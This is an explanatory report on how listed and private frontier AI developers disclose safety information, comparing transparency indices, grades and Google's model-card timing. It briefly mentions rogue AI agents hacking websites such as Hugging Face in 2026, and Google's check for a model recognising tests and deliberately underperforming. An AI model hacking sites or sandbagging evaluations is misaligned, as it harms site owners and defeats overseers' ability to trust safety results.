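# Safety transparency of listed and privately held frontier AI developers

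## Who is listed, who is private, and what safety transparency covers

Safety transparency is the public disclosure of how a developer trained an AI model, what risks it tested for, what it found, what safeguards exist and what has gone wrong. It matters most for frontier developers, which train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Six American companies in this group are Google (maker of Gemini), Meta (Llama), Microsoft (which trains its own models and also sells OpenAI's), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok).

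These six companies publish very different amounts about safety, and they also differ in ownership. Google, Meta and Microsoft have long been listed, meaning their shares, or their parent's shares, trade on a stock exchange, so they must publish regular reports for investors. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI developed as privately held companies, whose shares do not trade on an exchange and which do not have to publish regular financial reports. The question is whether being listed explains any of the difference in safety disclosure.

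### Why the answer is not obvious

US securities law requires listed companies to report their results every quarter, describe their main risks every year, and answer to shareholders for false statements. Private companies can keep nearly all of this information to themselves. If the openness required of listed companies extended to safety, Google, Meta and Microsoft would disclose more about it than privately held developers do.

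Congress wrote securities law for investors, who need different facts from the people who use a model or live with its effects. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, gave its first earnings report as a listed company on 4 August 2026. CBS News' *SpaceX shows strong growth in its first earnings report since going public* (2026) led with a quarterly loss of $541 million and revenue of $7.8 billion. Investors can use those figures to value the shares, but a biologist who wants to know whether Grok could help an amateur grow a pathogen needs other information.

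Some safety information matters to shareholders too, because a safety failure that leads to a lawsuit, a ban or a withdrawn product costs them money. Much of what a listed company must disclose depends on materiality, the legal test of whether a reasonable investor would consider a fact important. A danger mainly to people other than shareholders can fail that test, particularly at a company that earns most of its money from advertising or office software.

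Listing might even lead a company to publish less about safety. If the share price falls, shareholders can sue and quote what the company has published about a model's dangers, so cautious lawyers may prefer that it publish less. Private companies also have reasons to publish that are unrelated to securities law: to recruit researchers who care about safety, reassure business customers and influence legislators. Listing could therefore increase transparency, reduce it or have no effect.

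Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a different link between listing and safety. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports an interview in which he called September 2026 "an ill-advised moment to go public" given events in AI safety, and said OpenAI must be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". If that is right, listing affects what a company does about safety, and affects disclosure only indirectly. The remark is fairly weak evidence, though, because it comes from an executive explaining a delay, and OpenAI also had financial reasons to wait. Ma notes that in June, after SpaceX's shares had jumped and then tumbled, the company was already leaning towards a later date. OpenAI also already has shareholders, although they cannot sell on an exchange.

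### Listing status, company by company

A company that wants to list in the United States files a registration document, the S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the sale of shares. The table shows the listing status of each of the six companies on 5 December 2026 and how the company reached it.

| Developer | Starting point | Changes in 2026 | Status on 5 December 2026 |
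|---|---|---|---|
| Google (parent company: Alphabet) | Listed since 2004 | None | Listed |
| Meta | Listed since 2012 | None | Listed |
| Microsoft | Listed since 1986 | None | Listed |
| xAI | Private | 2 February: SpaceX, itself private, buys xAI. 12 June: SpaceX shares begin trading | Part of a listed company |
| Anthropic | Private | 19 November: shares begin trading | Listed |
| OpenAI | Private | 8 June: announces a confidential S-1 | Private; listing expected in the first half of 2027 |

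xAI took the least direct route. Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, reported the purchase on 2 February, and SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the same day as the effective date. For the next four months xAI belonged to a company that was still private. That ended with the first day of trading, 12 June, which Ruwitch (2026), in *SpaceX IPO makes history as largest ever*, covered. (An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the public.) Since then outside shareholders have had a right to regular reports on SpaceX, but little power over it. In its S-1 SpaceX expected Musk to hold about 82 percent of the votes after the offering.

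The SEC declared Anthropic's registration effective on 18 November, according to Anthropic (2026), and the company's shares began trading on Nasdaq the next day (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

OpenAI's expected listing date has moved several times. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported that the company had made no final decision on timing when it announced its confidential S-1 on 8 June. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027 or sooner, according to CNBC, as relayed in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026). Altman dropped the "or sooner" in his September interview. The latest reports, from the first two days of December, point to the first half of 2027. They are *OpenAI Delays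 IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) and *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026), both from minor outlets, and the second relays the Financial Times. Faisal adds that OpenAI had secured about $11 billion of a private funding round of up to $20 billion. A private company can evidently raise sums of this size, and it need not show anyone else what it shows those investors about its finances or its models.

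### How to date the evidence

Two companies changed between listed and private status in one year, so the date matters when comparing the two groups. Each piece of evidence is classified by the company's status on the date the evidence describes, even if it was published later. For example, if researchers publish a ranking in July 2026 from documents they gathered in May, xAI counts as private in that ranking, although its parent was listed by July.

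SpaceX restated its past accounts to include xAI's results for all the periods shown, because Musk controlled both companies. That is reasonable for comparing revenue from year to year, but treating safety disclosures the same way would be a mistake. It would credit SpaceX with a 2025 report on Grok, although xAI did not join SpaceX until 2026.

The rule also settles some less clear cases. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access, as Ma reported. Anthropic had by then filed confidentially to list, according to Dina, but its shares would not trade for another two months. The commitment therefore counts as the act of a private company, although a company about to sell shares may already behave somewhat like a listed one. This difficulty is greater with an S-1, which describes a company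 that is still private but is written only because that company wants to list. The S-1s of SpaceX and Anthropic are best read as evidence about the change of status, not as examples of what private companies choose to publish.

Nearly all the scores in the published transparency indices are for dates before June 2026, when none of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had yet become part of a listed company. By 5 December, xAI had been part of a listed company for less than six months, and Anthropic's shares had traded for a little over two weeks. Most of the evidence therefore compares three companies that were listed throughout with three that were private, and the listed three are also older, larger and less dependent on AI for their income.

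### Four documents, their readers and their penalties

The six companies publish most of their safety disclosures in system cards or safety frameworks, and put most of what they must tell investors in an S-1 or a 10-K.

A **system card**, which some companies call a model card, is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests and safeguards. It can run from a page or two to several hundred, and its readers are mostly researchers, journalists, business customers and officials. No agency approves it before publication. If it contains a falsehood, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, or a state attorney general could bring a case. Newer transparency laws, including California's, add penalties for some false statements about catastrophic risk.

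A **safety framework** is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. OpenAI calls its framework the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic calls its the Responsible Scaling Policy. The core of a framework is a set of risk thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which the policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. The people who read system cards also read frameworks, and the same authorities could act on a false statement in either. False statements are harder to prove in a framework because it consists largely of promises, which the company can rewrite, and breaking a promise does not in itself make it a false statement. A company's claim that it followed its framework can still be a false statement.

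The **S-1** is the registration document a company files with the SEC before it first sells shares to the public. It contains audited accounts, a description of the business and a long list of risks. Prospective investors and their analysts and lawyers read it. SEC staff review it and send back questions, but they do not vouch for it, and the cover of SpaceX's filing carries the standard notice that the SEC has not judged the prospectus's "adequacy or accuracy". Investors who bought shares can later sue over a materially false statement, the SEC can bring a civil case, and the Justice Department can prosecute deliberate fraud. A company may first submit a draft S-1 to SEC staff confidentially, and the public cannot read it until shortly before the company starts marketing its shares. OpenAI is at that stage, so the public has not yet learned anything about its models from its S-1.

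The **10-K** is the annual report a listed company files with the SEC. Shareholders and analysts read it, and the chief executive and finance chief must each certify it. The SEC and shareholders can act on a false statement, and federal prosecutors can act if the falsehood is deliberate. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft file one every year. SpaceX and Anthropic, the two companies that changed status, should file their first in early 2027.

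A company faces its heaviest liability for the S-1 and the 10-K, but neither form has an item for the results of a model's safety tests. Those results appear in system cards, where the risk of punishment is lower. Shareholders can still sue over misleading statements that a company makes outside its filings, so the same system card may carry more legal weight once the company is listed.

### Six questions for each company

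Six questions divide safety transparency into parts that a reader can check, since the length of a company's reports is a poor measure of how much it discloses. The questions cover only disclosure, so a company could answer all of them fully and still release a dangerous model, and a careful company could answer few of them.

1. **Does a report appear with each release?** Customers and outside researchers start using a model on the day it comes out, so a report that follows weeks later misses the period when they most need it. Coverage matters as well as timing. A developer may document its flagship model thoroughly and say little about a smaller or updated version that millions of people use.

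2. **What does it say of training data and computing power?** A useful answer states where the data came from, for instance web pages, licensed archives, users' conversations or the output of other models. Computing power, which developers count in arithmetic operations, gives outsiders a rough idea of how capable a model may be, and some laws use it to decide which models they cover. Companies have commercial reasons to keep both secret, because competitors could use the information and copyright holders could sue over it.

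3. **Which dangerous capabilities were tested, with what results?** The usual candidates are help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, and the ability to deceive or escape human oversight. A bare statement that a model is safe enough to release tells a reader very little. A score does better, provided that the report also describes the test, what human experts or earlier models achieved on it, and how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's full ability.

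4. **Are outside testers named?** Third-party evaluation means testing of a model by people outside the company that built it. With a name, a reader can look up the tester's own account and compare it with the company's. The terms matter too: how long the testers had, whether they saw the model without its safeguards, and whether the company could stop them publishing.

5. **Are risk thresholds stated?** A company that fixes a threshold before testing gives outsiders something to hold it to. Without one, it can look at the results first and then decide that they are acceptable. Thresholds also vary in precision, from a measurable level of performance to a phrase such as "significant uplift" that the company interprets for itself.

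6. **Are incidents and unreleased models reported?** A report written for launch day cannot cover what happens afterwards. Ma describes a run of incidents in 2026 in which rogue AI agents hacked websites, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. System cards also tend to leave out models that a company uses internally and never sells, since it usually writes a card only when it releases something. Those models can be more capable than anything on the market, and outsiders have no means of testing them.

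## What the two main indices measure and how the companies score

Two published ratings cover most of the six companies. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led from Stanford University, counts how many of 100 specified facts a developer discloses about its main model. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other products build on.) The AI Safety Index gives each developer school-style grades from a panel of experts convened by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The Stanford score depends only on disclosure, while the AI Safety Index grades also depend on how a company behaves.

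Among the companies in this report, Anthropic ranks first and xAI last in both ratings, and both companies were private on the dates the ratings describe. Google, OpenAI and Meta rank between them. Neither rating currently covers Microsoft.

### How the transparency index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and is still the latest edition. It came out on 9 December 2025, the date of the announcement by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). It assessed each company's flagship model as of May 2025, including Gemini 2.5 for Google, Llama 4 for Meta, Claude 4 for Anthropic, o3 for OpenAI and Grok 3 for xAI. These models are now old, and the scores describe what the companies had disclosed by the late summer of 2025, when OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were private.

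Each of the 100 facts is a yes-or-no indicator worth one point:

- 34 "upstream" indicators concern what went into the model, such as training data, computing power and cost.
- 30 "model" indicators concern the model itself, including its design, the tests it went through, its safeguards and the terms of its release.
- 36 "downstream" indicators concern its use, for instance who uses it, what the company forbids and how it watches for misuse.

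The researchers asked each of 23 companies to write a report answering all 100 questions. Seven agreed, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. For six others, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers compiled the reports themselves from company websites, system cards, papers and documents submitted to regulators. They also built an AI agent to search the same sources and checked its findings by hand.

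Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia declined to take part. Wan and colleagues list some of the reasons companies gave, without saying which company gave which. One company did not regard itself as an AI developer, another thought this sort of transparency inappropriate for a firm that sells to businesses, and a third said its team was too busy. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

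Two researchers scored every indicator independently. They agreed on 89.4 percent of the 1,300 decisions and settled the other 138 by discussion. Each company then received its draft scores and had a week to send a first reply. In their replies, companies clarified or corrected about 19 indicators on average, which raised their scores by nearly 10 points.

A company that writes its own report has an advantage because it can disclose information that no outsider could have found. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as much on average as the rest. Part of that gap is probably because the companies that declined to write one are generally reluctant to disclose. Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on something already public, such as whether anyone can download the model. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 out of six on these, and the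 others averaged 3.5.

The method somewhat disadvantages Anthropic and xAI. Anthropic, however, responded in detail to its draft and still scored higher than Google, Meta and OpenAI. xAI's score may be a little too low.

### What earns a point

The first of the 100 indicators covers the methods a developer uses to acquire its training data. The scoring rule lists six: taking existing public datasets, crawling the web, using data from the company's own products, licensing data from others, paying people to create it, and generating it with models. A seventh category covers any other method. The researchers give a sample answer in which an imaginary company names three methods it uses and two it does not.

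Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* records that Anthropic earned this point with a passage from the Claude 4 system card. In it, Anthropic said it trained the model on public web pages, non-public data from third parties, material from labelling services and paid contractors, conversations of users who had opted in, and data it generated itself. The scorers could match each item to a category on their list.

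Google gave a longer answer in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*. It said it uses "most of these industry methods" and then, after "for example", listed the contents of its training data: web documents, code, images, audio and video. The scorers did not award the point because a reader could not tell which methods Google used or whether the description was complete.

The standard requires completeness but little detail. Anthropic's passage names no websites, publishers or contractors, and it gives no proportions. For later indicators on the five largest sources of public datasets, licensed data and synthetic data, Anthropic replied that the information was proprietary, and scored zero each time. It gave that reply, in the same words, for 27 of the 100 indicators.

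Google missed the first point but scored four out of 12 for data acquisition, against Anthropic's three. It earned its points by disclosing that it generates synthetic data with its own earlier and current Gemini models, explaining what the synthetic data was for, describing how websites can block its crawler, and explaining how it tells users that it may train on their data. When Google refused to answer, it usually gave a reason. It argued that publishing details of the data could help an attacker tamper with the data, and that publishing the amount of computation could help a competitor work out how Google builds its models.

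### Scores by topic

The table gives the percentage of indicators each company satisfied on the 15 largest topics, with the number of indicators in brackets. The totals in the last row also include 11 indicators on four smaller topics that the table leaves out.

| Topic | Google | Meta | Anthropic | OpenAI | xAI | Average of 13 companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition (12) | 33% | 33% | 25% | 8% | 0% | 31% |
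| Data properties, such as size and languages (5) | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| Computing power (9) | 11% | 22% | 0% | 0% | 11% | 26% |
| Basic facts about the model (4) | 0% | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 38% |
| Access to the model (4) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Capabilities (4) | 25% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 40% |
| Risks (5) | 20% | 20% | 60% | 60% | 0% | 32% |
| Mitigations built into the model (5) | 40% | 0% | 80% | 80% | 0% | 37% |
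| Release (8) | 88% | 50% | 75% | 63% | 50% | 69% |
| Usage data (5) | 0% | 0% | 60% | 20% | 0% | 25% |
| Impact (7) | 29% | 14% | 29% | 14% | 0% | 29% |
| Monitoring after release (7) | 43% | 29% | 57% | 71% | 0% | 43% |
| Policy on the model's behaviour (4) | 75% | 75% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 67% |
| Policy on acceptable use (5) | 80% | 40% | 100% | 60% | 60% | 69% |
| Safeguards in products and for customers (5) | 100% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 40% | 75% |
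| **Total score out of 100** | **41** | **31** | **46** | **35** | **14** | **40.69** |

(One passage of the paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only 46 and 31 fit the published average.)

The percentages make some of these differences look larger than they are. Google and Meta satisfied only one more of the 12 data acquisition indicators than Anthropic. Their lead over OpenAI, which satisfied one, and xAI, which satisfied none, is larger. All five companies did badly on computing power, and none disclosed how much computation it used to train its model. Meta got its two points there for using its own data centres and for estimating its carbon emissions. Meta does well on basic facts about the model, perhaps partly because anyone can download Llama 4, which leaves less of the design to hide.

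The companies rank differently on risks, where Anthropic and OpenAI satisfied three of the five indicators, Google and Meta satisfied one each, and xAI satisfied none. Wan and colleagues found that, of these five companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI had tested their model for risks before release and published the results at the time of release. They were also the only two that had named the outside parties they hired to evaluate risks. No company except IBM published enough for an outsider to repeat its risk tests.

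Mitigations are the measures a company trains into a model or puts around it to reduce the risks. Anthropic and OpenAI each described their mitigations, matched them to particular risks, reported how well they worked and explained how the company protects its model from theft. Google described its mitigations and its protection against theft but did not report how well the mitigations worked. Meta and xAI earned no points.

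Seventeen indicators cover risks, mitigations and monitoring after release, the three topics closest to safety. OpenAI satisfied 12 of these, Anthropic 11, Google 6, Meta 3 and xAI none. For readers who care mainly about safety, this seems a better summary than the total scores, which put Google ahead of OpenAI because Google disclosed more about its data and release process. But 17 indicators are few, and others could reasonably count different ones as safety indicators. Disclosure of risk thresholds, for instance, is classed under release. Seven of the 13 companies disclosed theirs, but xAI did not.

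Fear of lawsuits may partly explain why some companies disclose little about their models' risks, as well as their training data. Wan and colleagues point out that a published account of a model's risks might help a customer who later sues. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI and Anthropic also face lawsuits and still published their risk results.

Results on individual indicators also do not divide neatly between listed and private companies. Google had the same result as OpenAI on 78 of the 100 indicators and the same as Anthropic on 77, but matched Meta, the other listed company, on only 68. OpenAI and Anthropic matched on 85. Five companies are too few for a statistical comparison of listed and private developers, and any such comparison must also classify them correctly. Wan and colleagues describe xAI as one of six established firms that are "all publicly traded",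 but xAI was privately held in 2025. The average they give for the six firms, 46.4, is the average of the five excluding xAI.

IBM, a listed company, scored 95, the highest result in the history of the index. Being listed evidently does not prevent a developer from disclosing nearly everything the index covers. But IBM is a poor guide to Google or Meta, because the model it submitted cost about $10 million to build, by its own estimate, and it sells to businesses that want assurances about where the data came from.

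### Earlier editions

The researchers published their first edition in October 2023 and their second in May 2024. The table shows the six companies' scores in each year, with a dash where the researchers did not score a company.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Microsoft | – | 62 | – |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
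| xAI | – | – | 14 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 40.69 |
| Number of companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |

Even the best companies scored only 47 to 54 in the first year, 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Scores rose sharply in 2024, mostly because the procedure changed. In 2023 the researchers gathered public information themselves, but in 2024 they asked companies to write reports, and many companies used the reports to publish facts for the first time.

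Microsoft's 62 in 2024 was the best result among the six companies, but it was for Phi-2, a small model released for research. The score is weak evidence of how open Microsoft would be about a frontier model, and it is too old to establish how open the company is in 2026.

For 2025 the researchers kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged. Another 55 were new, and the other 36 came from changing, splitting or merging old ones. Many indicators became harder to satisfy. For example, a company could previously earn a point for any clear description of what its model could do, even an incomplete one, but now it must list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. A few became easier, because a company can now earn a point by stating that it lacks a piece of information and naming who has it, such as the owner of the computers it rents. Scores from 2024 and 2025 are therefore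 not directly comparable, and the fall in the average from 58 to 40.69 may exaggerate how much less companies disclosed.

It is safer to compare companies within each year and then see how their order changed. Among the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth. Anthropic rose to second in 2025, behind the Israeli company AI21 Labs, even though Anthropic was the only one of the six that did not write its own report that year.

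Companies also dropped or reduced some specific disclosures, and new questions cannot account for these losses. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. It explained in the GPT-4 system card how it enforces its usage rules, but wrote much less about this in the o3 card. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 that set out which kinds of behaviour it restricted, but published no such report for Llama 4. It had also disclosed how many chips it used, but in 2025 it gave only the type of chip and the total hours of use.

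Meta was a listed company throughout these years and OpenAI a private one, and both became less open. Meta's score halved between 2024 and 2025 without any change in its listing status. Commercial causes are more likely, and Wan and colleagues connect the losses to AI's move from a research field to a commercial market.

### What a transparency score cannot show

The scorers decide whether a company's statement answers the question. They do not inspect the data or the computers behind it, so a false answer would earn the same point as a true one.

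Companies can earn points for disclosures that are true but trivial. All 13 earned points for publishing terms of use and a log of changes to the model, both of which mainly serve the company and its customers. xAI earned one of the 34 upstream points, for disclosing that it trains on its own computers. Disclosing the organisation chart of the team that built a model counts as much as disclosing the results of the model's risk tests. A company could therefore raise its score quickly by answering only the easy questions.

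The index also covers only one model from each company, so a developer loses no points for disclosing nothing about its smaller models. None of the 100 indicators measures whether a company discloses risk test results for models it keeps for internal use.

The researchers declare some connections to the companies. Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had settled the scores, according to the paper. The Stanford centre has partnerships with Google and IBM. It would be hard to bias many yes-or-no answers, because a second person scores them separately and anyone can read them afterwards, and Google's score of 41 does not suggest favouritism. The researchers' own judgement has the most effect in the choice of the 100 questions.

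### How the AI Safety Index works

The fourth and latest edition of the other rating, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July 2026. Earlier editions came out in November 2024, July 2025 and December 2025. The 2026 edition covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Meta, xAI, the Chinese developers Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and Mistral of France. It does not cover Microsoft. The institute chose the companies mainly by their models' April 2026 rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard, and by whether they were still investing in frontier models. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia.

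The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, mostly from public material such as system cards, research papers, test results and news reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey about matters that companies seldom publish, such as how they treat whistleblowers and their relationships with outside testers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta answered, but xAI did not, for the first time since the index began. The institute publishes the completed surveys.

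This edition covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, nine days before SpaceX's shares began trading, so it classifies OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as private, as the transparency index does.

Seven experts in AI and its governance then graded the companies, each covering the domains closest to their field. They graded against fixed standards and did not rank the companies against each other. They could decide how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. The institute averaged their grades for each domain and then averaged the six domain scores, on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

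| Domain | Google DeepMind | Meta | Anthropic | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | D+ | C+ | C+ | D- |
| Current harms | C | D- | B- | C | F |
| Safety frameworks | C | C- | B- | C+ | D |
| Existential safety | D | F | D+ | D+ | F |
| Governance and accountability | C- | D+ | B | C | F |
| Information sharing | B- | D+ | B+ | B- | D |
| **Overall** | **C (2.01)** | **D+ (1.32)** | **C+ (2.66)** | **C (2.28)** | **F (0.65)** |

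The institute gives OpenAI a C in its table of results and a C+ in the text. The C is consistent with how the institute converted the other averages to grades, which was by rounding down. Rounding down also kept xAI from getting a D-, which required an average of 0.7.

Information sharing is the domain closest to safety transparency, and Anthropic has a clear lead in it. It was the only company to publish both its system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) and a specification of how its models should behave. OpenAI published a specification but not its prompts, xAI published some prompts but no specification, and Google DeepMind and Meta published neither.

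Google DeepMind nevertheless received a B- and xAI a D. The difference must come from the other eight indicators, most of which have little to do with documents about a model. They include whether a company signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whether its leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, how it reports serious incidents, what position it takes on safety legislation, and whether it completed the institute's survey. The grade is therefore a weaker guide to what a company publishes about its models than its title suggests.

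The risk assessment grades also partly reflect transparency, because reviewers could grade only the tests that companies had disclosed. Google DeepMind's grade matches those of Anthropic and OpenAI, although the institute notes that Google's model cards are slightly less detailed. Google did worse in the transparency index, where it scored one point out of five for risks. It may have improved since then, as the grades are based on evidence about a year newer. The panel could also give partial credit, which the index's yes-or-no indicators do not allow.

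The reviewers found some gaps at every company. None had run a controlled experiment on whether its flagship model helps people cause harm, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. Only OpenAI disclosed the timing of its outside testing relative to its internal use of a model, and that testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing this, because readers cannot tell whether the other companies did the same or worse.

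### Meta's rise and xAI's fall

Between December 2025 and July 2026, Meta moved from sixth place to fourth, and its overall grade rose from D to D+. It had published a fuller safety framework, with more on how it identifies risks and how they might lead to harm, and had carried out more internal and external tests. Reviewers also noticed a change in its attitude towards the risks of advanced AI after it reshuffled its leadership. They still thought its framework inadequate on chemical and biological weapons, and Meta had still not disclosed its thresholds. Meta was a listed company throughout, so its listing does not explain the improvement. The institute mentions approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the EU as background to the new frameworks, and these deadlines would have affected private companies too.

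xAI went the other way, from fourth place to seventh and from a D to an F. One reviewer wrote of "gaping holes" in its risk assessment, which had no results on whether its models could automate AI research. The panel found no procedure connecting xAI's risk thresholds to its decisions about releasing a model, and no sign of a substantial safety team. Not returning the survey cannot have helped.

Some of the fall has little to do with transparency, because a company's grade can drop when the institute starts counting something new or when the company's product causes harm, even if what the company publishes hasn't changed. For this edition, the institute added indicators on serious incidents and military use to the current harms domain. xAI received an F in that domain, and reviewers cited reports that people had used Grok to produce sexual images of children and to undress people in photographs.

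xAI's fall did coincide with SpaceX's purchase of the company and its preparations to sell shares. It would be rash to make much of this. Anthropic was also preparing to list, and it kept its C+ and its first place.

The reviewers concluded that listed and private developers alike, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause development if their models came close to dangerous limits. In some cases, they did so by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Competition seems a likelier explanation for this than securities law.

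### What a grade cannot show

The Future of Life Institute's grades measure transparency to some unknown extent, even in domains meant to assess conduct. The institute acknowledges that its panel often cannot distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that keeps good practices secret, because companies decide what to disclose. The panel also has to assume that official statements are true.

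Openness can lower a company's grade. Reviewers criticised Anthropic's framework for its retreat from an earlier promise on pausing. They could trace the change because Anthropic had published that promise. A company that had never promised anything would have avoided this criticism but lost marks for having no framework.

Outsiders also cannot check how the panel arrived at its results. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether the seven reviewers agreed on Meta's D+ or whether it averages high and low grades. Because there are no fixed weights, two reviewers could read the same evidence and grade different things. The transparency index is much easier to check because its researchers publish every answer with the reason for each score.

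The graders also have strong views, and some campaign for regulation, including Sneha Revanur, who founded the advocacy group Encode. In comments that the Future of Life Institute published with the results, David Krueger of the University of Montreal calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous", and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, says companies now plan to release systems even when this is demonstrably unsafe. The graders may well be right, but a panel that considered extinction from AI unlikely would probably have given less weight to existential safety, a domain in which no company scored above a D+, and might have given Meta a higher grade.

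The panel's views affect the comparison most through the information-sharing grade. Reviewers marked Anthropic up for supporting safety legislation and criticised OpenAI and Google DeepMind for resisting it. OpenAI claims to favour openness, so it is fair to criticise its opposition to SB 53, a California transparency law. But this opposition is lobbying, which a reader could learn about without OpenAI disclosing anything about its models.

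## What Google, Meta and Microsoft publish about their models

Google, Meta and Microsoft were listed long before any of them trained a frontier model, but they differ in what they publish, which suggests that listing does not have a strong effect on safety disclosure. In 2026 Google and Meta each published a report of around a hundred pages on a leading model. Microsoft has published detailed papers on its own small models and much less on its first large one. For the OpenAI models Microsoft sells, customers have to rely mainly on OpenAI's safety reports.

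Google's long safety report covers Gemini 4 Argon, a model that Google surpassed within a month. Google announced Argon on 30 September 2026, and on 28 October Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, called Carbon "our strongest model". Gemini 4 Neon followed in November and scored one point higher than Carbon on Artificial Analysis's combined index of test results. Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

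### When Google's reports appear

Google's worst delay in publishing a model card was for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it released in an experimental version on 25 March 2025 without one. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google had committed to publishing its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessment results. A spokesperson told Fortune on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming". Google had still not published the card a week later, when Fortune (2025) ran its story.

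Google published the model card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release, and described the training data only in general terms. It later reported that the model had improved significantly in some dangerous areas but had not reached any of the company's risk thresholds. The delay therefore does not seem to have hidden an alarming result, but people were using the model for weeks before they could know that.

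Google did better with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. A commenter on the newsletter thezvi noted that this time Google released the model card and safety results with the model, but was disappointed that the company did not name its outside testers.

The timing for Argon is harder to judge. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced on 30 September that the model would be "rolling out soon". *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the first users were cybersecurity specialists whom Google had vetted, and that they got a version without the usual guardrails. Google dated the model card 13 October and published its account of the model's safety the same day. The first users therefore had the model for up to 13 days before the public could read about its risks. This is a much smaller problem than releasing an undocumented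 model to everyone, although these users had the version with the fewest restrictions.

Google released Carbon in the same two steps. Selected defenders got it first while Google adjusted its guardrails, according to *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026). General release followed on 10 November, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). A version of Google DeepMind's *Model cards* list with updates up to 5 November, eight days after the announcement, had no entry for Carbon. Google may have added a card for the general release. If it did not, the missing card would matter because Google promoted Carbon for its cybersecurity skills, and Argon's results may understate what a stronger model can do.

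Google's coverage of smaller models is good. The same list has 16 Gemini model cards dated 2026, including cards for cheap "Flash-Lite" versions and for models that handle only audio or images. The dates are for the latest update, so they do not show how many cards came out on time.

Overall, Google's timing has improved since Gemini 2.5 Pro, most clearly with Gemini 3 Pro. The improvement may be hard to sustain if Google keeps releasing a new frontier model every three or four weeks.

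### What the Argon report covers

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers three kinds of misuse: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each, Google describes how someone might use the model to do harm, compares the model's abilities with a threshold, and discusses tests by outsiders. It also explains how its testers tried to draw out the model's full ability. In the weapons section, it considers whether the model recognised that it was being tested and deliberately did badly, which would make a low score meaningless.

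Another part covers loss of control, in which a model acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it. There Google also assesses whether Argon speeds up AI research. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration", but also that some parts of the work are becoming automated while humans stay involved. The second finding is more informative than a bare statement that the model is below the threshold, because outsiders learn something from it about how AI research is changing.

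Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) sets capability thresholds, which Google calls Critical Capability Levels. It also commits Google to checking for these levels throughout a model's life and to preparing safeguards in advance.

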